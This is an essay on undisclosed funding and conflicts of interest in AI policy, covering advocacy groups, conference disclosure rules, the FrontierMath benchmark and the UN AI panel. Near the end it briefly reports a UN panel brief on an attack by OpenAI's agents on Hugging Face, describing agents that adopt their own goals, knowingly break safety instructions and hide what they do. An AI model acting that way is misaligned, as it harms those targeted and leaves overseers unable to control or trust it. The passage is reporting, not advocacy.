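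Sometimes even the recipient is hard to find, because a nonprofit that doesn't legally exist has no tax return of its own to look up. *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that Digital First, which calls itself a nonprofit working to close the digital divide, has no legal existence. Nathan Leamer, who has long-standing ties to the consulting firm that created Digital First, replied that it was a project within American Resolve, a registered advocacy group.

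### Advocacy groups that hide their backers

Many advocacy groups register as 501(c)(4) organizations, a US tax category that lets them lobby freely and do some election work without publishing their donors. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, must name their donors. But when a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's donor list shows only the 501(c)(4)'s name.

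Critics call money from undisclosed donors "dark money". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and leading industry figures gave to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The true total may be higher because the count can't include gifts that stayed secret.

A coalition that hides its main supporter misleads people much more directly than a think tank that does the same, because a coalition has little to offer except its supporters' names. A reader can check a think tank's data and reasoning without knowing who paid for them, even if most won't.

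In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) announced their support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed California ballot measure. OpenAI's role in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was much less obvious to the groups that the coalition approached. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* relays a San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI provided all of the coalition's funding, but that the coalition did not mention the company in its outreach messages or on its website.

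Zukas (2026) gives more detail in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From*, a VPN company's blog post that also draws on the Standard. The February emails came with a flyer that named OpenAI only in legally required fine print, and by March that disclosure was gone. Two of the 14 organizations the coalition listed at its launch resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had already declined to join for the same reason.

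OpenAI and coalition members said they were "fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. Their reply doesn't address the complaint, which was about the emails.

**Build American AI** is a 501(c)(4) tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC that received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It had about $50 million in cash in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told a reporter in May that four entities funded his work and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say".

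Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes the couple's support for Leading the Future as personal and rejects "tactics like astroturfing", or passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one. OpenAI published it about two months after the reports on the child-safety coalition.

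Even if the denials are true, the Brockmans' money could have reached Leamer's group indirectly, because Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds it. This may be why Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, calls the group "backed by" OpenAI's president. But Leamer named OpenAI itself, which contradicts the denials unless he was speaking loosely. Election filings do little to resolve this. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, they show $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, which is 1% of the cash that Build American AI held eight months later.

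Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among the AI policy issues on its website. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections.

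Public First Action nevertheless passed at least $5.5 million to allied super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concludes that this money must have come from other, undisclosed donors. The group declined to discuss its donors, citing a general policy. Its spokesperson said it was amplifying the public's call for AI safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were "trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the super PAC side of the network, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

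Keeping donors secret is common in Washington. Transformer also acknowledges that secret AI development and secret donations pose different dangers, so Public First Action could want openness from AI companies without contradicting itself. But voters have the same reason to want to know who is trying to influence their vote, whichever side is paying. Leading the Future did better on this point by naming the donors to its super PAC, although it also funds a group that hides its own donors.

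### The case for donor privacy

Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. An engineer at an AI company who gives $2,000 to a group that wants the company regulated could lose a promotion over it. Naming rich donors can expose them to threats or to unwanted requests from other charities in the field. If organizations had to name every donor, some people would stop giving, and the organizations would depend even more on the large foundations that don't mind publicity.

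The US Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it refused to let Alabama force the group to hand over its membership list. Members who had been publicly identified in the past had lost their jobs and been threatened with violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but it had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the donor forms on a public website.

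The court has been much more willing to uphold disclosure requirements in elections. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) upheld laws that make campaigns name their contributors, but allowed exemptions for groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, also upheld disclosure rules for election advertising. All of these cases concern what a government can demand, so a think tank can still publish its donors' names and refuse money from anyone who objects.

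The argument for keeping donors private gets weaker as gifts get larger. The NAACP's members were private citizens in a hostile state, and none of them could have steered the organization by threatening to withdraw a membership fee. A foundation that supplies half of a think tank's budget can steer it by threatening to withdraw that money, and the foundation faces much less danger than an employee who criticizes an employer. Naming only donors who give above a minimum, such as Epoch AI's $70,000, protects most small donors, and readers lose little information. A minimum set as a share of the budget would work better, because $70,000 is trivial to some organizations and covers a year's rent and salaries at others.

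Anonymity also does less harm if the organization doesn't know who gave the money, since its staff can't try to please a donor they can't identify. But large donors usually talk to the organization before they give, so in most cases the people who might be influenced know the name that is withheld from readers.

Organizations can publish useful information about donors without naming them. Encode already reports that it has donors among the rank-and-file staff of every frontier AI company. If it also published the total they gave, readers could judge how much the gifts matter, and no employer could identify the donors.

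### Subpoenas and the Tarbell dispute

Fear of retaliation became more concrete in this field when OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had scrutinized its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), the company sought internal communications about their organizing and funding, and was looking for ties to Elon Musk, who was suing it over the restructuring. Advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation and an attempt to damage their credibility by hinting at links to Musk. OpenAI did not respond to the Chronicle's questions.

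OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. If a rival who was suing the company had secretly paid its critics, that would have mattered to the case and to the public. But a request for internal communications covers much more than a question about one donor, and a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to respond even if it has nothing to hide.

Published donor lists would have given OpenAI part of the information it sought without a subpoena. The episode therefore supports limiting what an opponent can demand in court more than it supports keeping large donors secret. American courts already impose some limits. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the constitutional right to associate can protect a campaign's internal messages from private opponents in a lawsuit.

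Critics can also use information about funders to discredit work without finding anything wrong with it. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about the story's author. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months, paid the author. The story mentioned one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

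OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the center never directs coverage and accused OpenAI of attacking the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving, another of Tarbell's funders, said it was not involved in coverage decisions.

Crosson has a point, because OpenAI complained about who had paid for the story, not about its accuracy. But the complaint was also fair. A funder of the reporter's fellowship appeared in the story, and readers should have been able to weigh that. Secrecy wouldn't have protected NBC, since OpenAI already knew who funded Tarbell. If NBC had published the disclosure with the original story, OpenAI would have had little to complain about except the findings.

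## What must papers and reports disclose?

NBC belatedly added a disclosure statement, a note that names a work's funders and its authors' relevant interests. A donor list is a poor substitute because it covers a whole organization, so readers can't tell which donors paid for a particular report or whether those donors saw a draft.

### What a full statement contains

FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, wrote unusually detailed instructions for its 2023 meeting, modeled on the practice of medical and other journals. Under FAccT's *Funding sources disclosure*, authors of accepted papers had to report:

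- everyone who supported the paper, including with data or computing power
- what each funder did at five stages: designing and running the study, getting the data, analyzing it, preparing or approving the manuscript, and deciding to submit it
- any interests from the previous 36 months that tied an author to an organization the paper might affect

If a funder had no role at a stage, authors had to state that too. Under this rule, an author can hide a funder's involvement only by writing something false, which most people find harder than leaving something out.

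Authors also had to disclose their employers if anyone else was involved in the paper. The 2022 edition of FAccT's *Funding sources disclosure* still accepted a basic version, in which a company's own researchers could truthfully declare "no additional sources of funding". One of the detailed samples on the same page includes that sentence but adds that the company's legal department helped review and approve the manuscript and decide whether to submit it.

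Long forms can also turn into boilerplate. In another of FAccT's samples, one sentence states that an invented company called NewCo took part in preparing and reviewing the manuscript, and the next states that it had no role in either.

FAccT asked what a funder did, but not how much it gave or what it had the right to do. If a contract lets a company block a paper, the authors will probably write with that in mind, and if the company never objects, they can still report that it had no role. For AI governance work, a full statement should give the amounts, what the funder could see, change or veto, and whether it did. It should also cover what the authors earn, own or expect from anyone with a stake in the findings.

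### What the main venues require

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, require a disclosure statement in the published paper. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* covers support for the paper and outside financial relationships over 36 months, regardless of the amount. It includes money "promised to be paid", so an author with a signed offer from an AI company would have to disclose the offer. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* is narrower and covers conflicts that could reasonably seem to influence the paper. It gives the example of industry funding for work that evaluates the funder's own product, which is close to what paid AI evaluators do.

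AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, does not mention funding in its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026). The call invites optional statements on ethics, possible harms and how the authors' backgrounds shaped the work. However, the AIES website lists the rules of its publisher, AAAI, among its policies. AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024) requires authors to notify the publisher of conflicts and disclose all financial support, which an author who read only the call could easily miss.

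Among journal policies, *Competing interests and funding* from Cambridge University Press, which publishes *Data & Policy*, defines competing interests most broadly, including political, religious and ideological ones. Taken literally, the definition would apply to nearly everyone who writes about AI governance, so authors have to judge which of their convictions to disclose.

| Venue | What authors must disclose | Who receives it |
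|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Support for the paper, and outside financial relationships over 36 months | Readers, after acceptance |
| ICML | Financial and other substantive conflicts, and sources of support | Senior organizers at submission, then readers in a brief statement |
| FAccT 2023 | Funders, their role at five stages, and authors' interests | Readers, after acceptance |
| FAccT 2027 | Use of generative AI, with funding and competing interests optional | Reviewers and readers |
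| AIES 2026 | Conflicts and all financial support, under AAAI's rules | AAAI for conflicts, unspecified for funding |
| Cambridge journals | Competing interests and funding, at many titles | Readers |

FAccT has weakened its disclosure requirements. Its author guide for next year's conference, updated in August (FAccT, 2026), requires only one closing statement, on the use of generative AI, which must cover even using ChatGPT to fix grammar. Authors may add a section on competing interests "if applicable", but the guide does not require them to mention a grant from OpenAI. A general conflict-of-interest policy from ACM, the conference's publisher, still applies to authors, but it is no replacement for a five-stage form.

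Reviewers at these conferences usually don't know who paid for a paper, because the conferences hide authors' identities during review and a funder's name could give them away. ICML has a sensible compromise. Its program chairs see the conflicts and can pass on limited details if reviewers need them to judge the work. At NeurIPS, authors add the statement only after acceptance, so it can help readers but can't affect the decision to publish.

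Conferences can punish authors who break the rules. AAAI says it will immediately remove papers that don't meet its standards. ICML can reject submissions and may share offenders' names with other conferences. But organizers don't see the contract between an author and a funder, so they mostly rely on others to notice violations.

### How often papers used to disclose

Before these rules, machine learning papers almost never contained a conflict of interest statement. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR, and found only three with an explicit statement (*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, 2020). Yet roughly 15% to 20% of the papers with only university authors named a company in their acknowledgments.

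The count of three understates how much the field disclosed. Hagendorff and Meding searched for "conflict of interest" and "disclosure", so they would have missed a section headed "competing interests". An acknowledgment that names Google is also a partial disclosure, though it might refer to a large grant or a helpful colleague. The count mainly shows that authors did not describe their company ties as conflicts. It is weak evidence about current practice, since NeurIPS was using a version of its present form by 2020.

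None of these rules covers work that skips peer review. Think tanks publish reports on their own websites, and researchers often post papers on arXiv, a public archive, before any conference reviews them. A conference can hold back a paper until its authors complete the form, but at a think tank, the managers who decide what to disclose may also have agreed the terms with the funder. The reports from OpenAI's 14 policy grants, for example, will probably name OpenAI, but no editor will require this.

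### FrontierMath: a benchmark with an unnamed sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. The best AI models at the time solved less than 2% of them. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, which Epoch kept unpublished so that AI models couldn't learn the answers in training.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. None of the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper on arXiv acknowledged OpenAI.

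On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. A fifth version of the paper appeared the same day, with a sentence thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from this sentence that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

Those facts came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in the comments. Epoch published its fuller account within days.

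Besiroglu wrote that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing both the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, asked for it before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 launch. It also said that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. The two accounts differ slightly, but they are compatible if Epoch could mention a sponsor without identifying it.

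Epoch told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and did not name the company. It gave them strict instructions about secrecy, such as not discussing problems by email. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that their non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems. According to the LessWrong post, most of them believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them. Besiroglu said the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work" and that Epoch should have made openness with them a non-negotiable condition.

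OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was reserving for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

Epoch's account of the holdout set changed within about a week. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called this an illusion of a holdout set, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the questions. He is right that the arrangement could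 not rule out deliberate cheating, but it would still stop Epoch's solutions from accidentally entering a training set.

### How much the secrecy mattered

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, and OpenAI has denied using the data to guide the model's development. Glazer believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quoted the AI skeptic Gary Marcus, who said nobody should take OpenAI seriously unless it explained how it had used the problems.

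Even under a ban on training, a company with its own copy of a benchmark can test dozens of experimental models on it and keep whichever methods raise the score. Rivals that can only ask Epoch to test a finished model don't have this advantage. Several commenters on LessWrong cared more about this than about the money, and one who had thought the affair minor changed their mind because of it.

The mathematicians had a separate complaint. Some may have joined to warn the world about dangerous AI progress, and might have refused to write problems that would help OpenAI make its models more capable. An acknowledgment in December came too late for them to decline. Disclosure to people who contribute their labor has to come before they agree to take part.

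### Epoch's funding page

Epoch AI's funding page now lists its paid collaborations as well as its larger donors. Listed clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with investment firms and government bodies. The entry for OpenAI in 2024/25 reads "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark". Epoch also commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

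According to the page, Epoch considers six questions before accepting a client. It asks whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether the project would improve understanding of AI, whether Epoch could learn from the client, and whether the fee at least matches what industry consultants charge. It also asks whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

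FrontierMath might have passed all six. OpenAI makes important decisions, and Epoch was free to publish results for any model, including results that would embarrass OpenAI. Editorial independence over the findings didn't help because the secrecy concerned the funding and the data, which Epoch's other promises do more to address.

| What went wrong | What would prevent it now |
|---|---|
| The contract let OpenAI keep its funding secret | Epoch's commitment to disclose industry sponsorship |
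| Many mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying | Epoch's promise, in its January 2025 account, to inform contributors before they take part |
| Readers did not know that OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch's commitment to disclose data access agreements |
| The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal | Nothing on the page |
| OpenAI could use the problems in-house and its rivals could not | Nothing on the page, though Epoch has changed its terms for a later benchmark |

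That later benchmark consists of unsolved problems, and Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions. On the benchmark's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch promises to grant this access uniformly and not exclusively to any entity. This is a better remedy than disclosure because it removes the unfair advantage instead of only warning readers about it.

Epoch's page gives less information about clients than about donors. It lists no amounts for paid work, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch's income came from OpenAI. One LessWrong commenter estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but Epoch could state the exact figure. Epoch may also leave out engagements under $30,000. That is reasonable for a general list, but a report that praises a company's model should still disclose a $25,000 fee from that company.

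Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which few readers would have thought to ask about. It therefore has a financial stake in the industry it studies in its research on chips and AI spending.

The quality of disclosure still varies between Epoch AI's pages. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a short project page, has only the line "This project is supported by OpenAI." *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which presents results on the hardest problems, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and refers readers to a conflict of interest statement. Disclosing the exclusive access takes only one more clause, and that access is the fact most likely to change how someone reads the scores.

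### A model statement

Suppose the Tern Institute, an invented think tank, publishes a report on how quickly five AI companies fix safety flaws that outsiders report to them. It ranks Corvane, an invented company, first. A full disclosure statement might read:

> Corvane paid the Tern Institute $180,000 for this report, about 6% of the institute's income this year, and gave us free model access worth $40,000 at list price. A general grant from the Quillby Foundation covered another $60,000 of staff time. The foundation had no role in the report and did not see a draft. Corvane proposed the topic but did not choose the other companies or the method. It read a full draft three weeks before publication. Our contract let it remove trade secrets, but not block or delay the report. It removed one table, on page 31, and we corrected four factual errors that it pointed out. Corvane also gave us its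 internal repair records, and we could not check whether they were complete. For the other four companies, we used public records. L. Brandt worked for Corvane until May 2025 and owns shares in it. P. Osei has had no relevant interests in the past 36 months. The institute is discussing a second contract with Corvane.

The vague version is much shorter:

> We thank Corvane and the Quillby Foundation for their generous support. The views in this report are the authors' own.

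Both sentences of the vague version are true. A suspicious reader would learn that Corvane gave money and might discount the ranking a little. But the most serious problem, which appears in the paragraph on data, is that Corvane's internal records may include quick repairs that never became public, while the other four companies got credit only for public repairs. That difference could put Corvane first even if the authors were honest and nobody at Corvane had asked for anything.

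The vague version also does not disclose the missing table, Brandt's shares or the possible second contract. It is unfair to the Quillby Foundation too, because it does not distinguish the foundation, which never saw a draft, from a company that removed part of the report.

The Tern Institute could publish the full statement only if its contract with Corvane allowed it. Epoch had given up that right before it had anything to disclose, so the parties should agree on the wording before they sign.

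## How are the interests of individual experts handled?

In the invented report on Corvane, L. Brandt disclosed shares in the company that ranked first. Besides publishing that fact, the Tern Institute could have kept Brandt off the report, asked Brandt to sell the shares, or barred anyone who had left Corvane so recently from assessing it. An organization may need such rules even if it takes no company money, because its staff, board members and advisers can own shares in AI companies, have partners who work at them, or hope to work at them themselves.

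There are four main tools for handling experts' interests. In a declaration, an expert discloses an interest to an employer or the public. Recusal keeps the expert out of a decision or project. Divestment means giving up a financial interest, usually by selling it. A waiting period is a required gap between two jobs, or between leaving a job and doing work that affects the former employer.

| Tool | Shares held now | A past job | A possible future job |
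|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Reveals them, but the owner keeps them | Reveals it | Reveals an offer or talks, but not a hope |
| Recusal | Keeps the owner away from work that could move the price | Works if someone decides how long the tie matters | Works once talks begin |
| Divestment | Removes the interest | Removes leftover shares, but not friendships | Does nothing |
| Waiting period | Does nothing | Lets loyalties fade | Makes a quick reward harder |

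The hardest conflicts of interest to manage involve jobs that experts hope to get. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI in two years has no financial stake to sell and probably nothing to declare, but has a reason not to annoy OpenAI. A waiting period before taking such a job helps a little, but is a heavy burden in a field with few employers. California, where many of the companies and evaluators are based, also voids most contracts that would stop someone from taking a new job. An organization can more easily make new hires wait before they work on matters involving their former employer, and require staff to report job discussions as soon as they start.

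### Recusal at GovAI and CSET

GovAI asks staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision. Those with a strong conflict must also withhold their opinions and any other input that could plausibly bias the outcome. This extra rule is sensible because a respected founder can sway a meeting without voting. But GovAI doesn't define "moderate" or "strong", and it doesn't promise to tell readers when someone has stepped aside.

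GovAI published the rule alongside the awkward example of its founder and former director, Allan Dafoe, who chaired its advisory board while heading long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles need careful attention. The board's recommendations were not binding, but GovAI had committed to following them and planned to make the board its trustees after becoming independent. The page was written before then, so Dafoe may have since stepped down as chair.

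Recusal suits a conflict that comes up occasionally. Dafoe's would have come up constantly, because GovAI studies and advises frontier AI companies, and DeepMind is one. Strict recusal would have kept him out of discussions about DeepMind, its rivals and any regulation that affected them, leaving him little to do as chair. If someone has to recuse themselves from most of an organization's work, a different role is probably better.

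CSET's internal register covers outside obligations and relationships as well as material interests, so an employee whose partner works at an AI company would probably have to declare it. Georgetown University's policy on financial conflicts also applies. According to CSET, the project lead and the director of people and operations decide what to do about a conflict. A project lead knows the work well enough to see where an interest could matter. But the lead also has a deadline and may not want to lose the team's best analyst, so it helps to involve someone from outside the project.

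### Divestment: Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In 2024, its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, including yearly outside audits. That summer, Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded, began selling tools for testing and protecting AI systems. Opponents of the bill said he stood to profit from a law he was promoting.

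Hendrycks responded by divesting his stake in Gray Swan and challenging the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own AI investments. The challenge was fair, since they had much larger sums at stake, but conflicts on one side don't excuse those on the other. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Hendrycks's divestment answered the complaint far better than disclosure would have, because he no longer held shares that a boom in AI audits could make more valuable. Disclosure would have left legislators to guess how much the shares affected his advice. But he divested only after critics had found the conflict, when the bill had already been in the legislature for months, and divesting couldn't undo his ties to his co-founders. He had avoided the problem from the start when he became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, taking a salary of one dollar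 and no equity.

Not everyone can divest so quickly. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell because staff may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, doesn't help much if the owner knows it holds only one AI company's shares. In these cases, the owner can give the shares away or recuse themselves. Small holdings through a broad index fund are different, and a rule that banned them would affect nearly everyone with a pension.

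### Open Philanthropy's notes on family and friends

When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it published an unusually candid declaration of interests. The grant page said that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

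Few grantmakers publish anything this personal, and outsiders would have been unlikely to find out without the note. But Karnofsky stayed involved in the partnership and joined OpenAI's board as part of it, so readers learned about the conflict without getting any of the protection that recusal would have given them.

The note was also soon out of date. Daniela Amodei later worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 she and her brother co-founded Anthropic, where she is president. Karnofsky, by then her husband, remained a senior figure at the largest funder of AI safety and went to work at Anthropic in 2025. A declaration attached to a single grant describes relationships on one date, so a funder whose staff have ties like these also needs to keep an up-to-date register.

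Divestment can't resolve a conflict that arises from a spouse's interests, because selling one's own shares achieves little if the spouse keeps theirs. That leaves disclosure and recusal, and recusal is difficult for a leader whose responsibilities all concern the spouse's industry.

### Should people who assess a company's safety hold its shares?

The case against letting staff hold shares is that it can give them a financial reason to oppose safety measures. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company holds $3 million of its shares and concludes that the company should delay a new model. If the delay cuts the share price by 10%, the researcher loses $300,000. A colleague paid the same amount in cash would lose nothing directly. The losses can be far larger for senior staff, who also have more influence over the decision.

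Some employees who hold equity say it barely affects them. They say they argue for commercially costly safety measures without thinking about their shares, and that their friends, colleagues and status bias them much more. Living and working among people who believe in a company probably does affect a person's judgment more than owning its shares. But people are poor judges of what influences them, and social bias is no reason to keep a financial bias that is much easier to remove, by selling the shares.

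Another defense is that many employees plan to give away much of their equity, and Anthropic has matched early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their shares. Pledging shares reduces an employee's personal financial conflict but can increase the conflict that comes from caring about the charities. If the researcher above pledges $1.5 million and the company adds $4.5 million in shares, a 10% fall in the share price costs the researcher $150,000 and the charities $600,000. A researcher who cares a lot about those charities may be more troubled by their loss than by the personal one.

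A more practical objection is that refusing equity would mean a huge pay cut. If companies paid safety staff less than the people who make models more capable, some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. The expense is a weak objection from a company that says safety comes first.

Owning equity can make an expert's warning more believable, because the expert could lose money by giving it. This works best inside a company, where colleagues hold the same shares. Outsiders often suspect that talk of danger is a way to advertise a powerful product, so they may not think a shareholder who gives a warning is risking any money.

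On balance, people whose main job is to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't own shares in the company that made it. The case is even stronger for outside evaluators, who give up much less by avoiding one company's stock. Apollo already recuses staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. A ban for other employees would have greater drawbacks, and it would achieve less because they have less say over safety decisions.

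### The UN panel: declared to the UN, but not to readers

Official expert bodies face the same conflicts but have much more public authority. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and summarize AI research for the world's governments. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and requires members to keep doing so after their appointment.

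Negotiators made this rule stricter but may have narrowed its scope. A June 2025 draft from the UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A later draft that month from the UN (2025) required disclosure but dropped those three adjectives. The final wording still covers interests that "may" affect impartiality, so a potential conflict should count, but it is less clear whether members must disclose an interest that only appears to be a conflict.

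The resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations. It does call for donations to the panel to be public, so a reader has a stronger claim to know who paid for members' travel than who pays their salaries. Short biographies on the panel's website list members' main posts, but not their shares, consulting fees or partners' jobs.

The resolution also lets employees of AI companies serve. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft among the members. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Members serve "in their personal capacity", so they don't speak for their employers, but their employers still pay them. The four can't outvote the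 other 36, and they know things that academics don't, but they could still influence a working group on their own specialty.

Governments can also be a source of conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members, Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert Russia nominated. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine claimed that this person helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

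The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report, published in July 2026, named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on technology wealth. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the report for omitting the amounts and conditions of this funding and any declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts, with rules for recusal. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and its publisher discloses its own Omidyar funding.

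The UN says it handles conflicts of interest internally. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, members must disclose their interests to keep their advice impartial, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a newsletter essay on overlapping appointments, praises the process. It reports that the UN assessed declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where it thought they were necessary. Assessing declarations is better than just filing them, but readers can't tell which members had conflicts or what they agreed to stay out of.

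The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to set its rules of procedure and apply them, including to themselves. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out that the resolution left those rules unwritten.

### What Byline Times reported

On September 21, 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its first short brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes its main concern, that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

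Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's acknowledgment is less damning than the headline suggests. The resolution requires members to declare any conflicts, on the assumption that some will have them. The UN's failure would be much more serious if it had not known about an important conflict or had ignored one.

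At least one such tie was already public. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. Its early donors included Open Philanthropy, which had funded OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic. These gifts don't give Bengio a share of either company's profits, and the brief did little to help OpenAI. Any bias is more likely to come from his and his donors' shared belief that advanced AI could escape human control. LawZero also raises money to work on that danger, so it could benefit when a UN panel calls the danger urgent.

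In July, Tucker and colleagues noticed that the panel's priorities resembled the research agendas of its most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but wanted the panel to explain how it chose its topics. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated the attack mainly as a problem with the model and should have paid more attention to the company's poor oversight and legal liability. They also raised concerns about the panel's "structural opacity."

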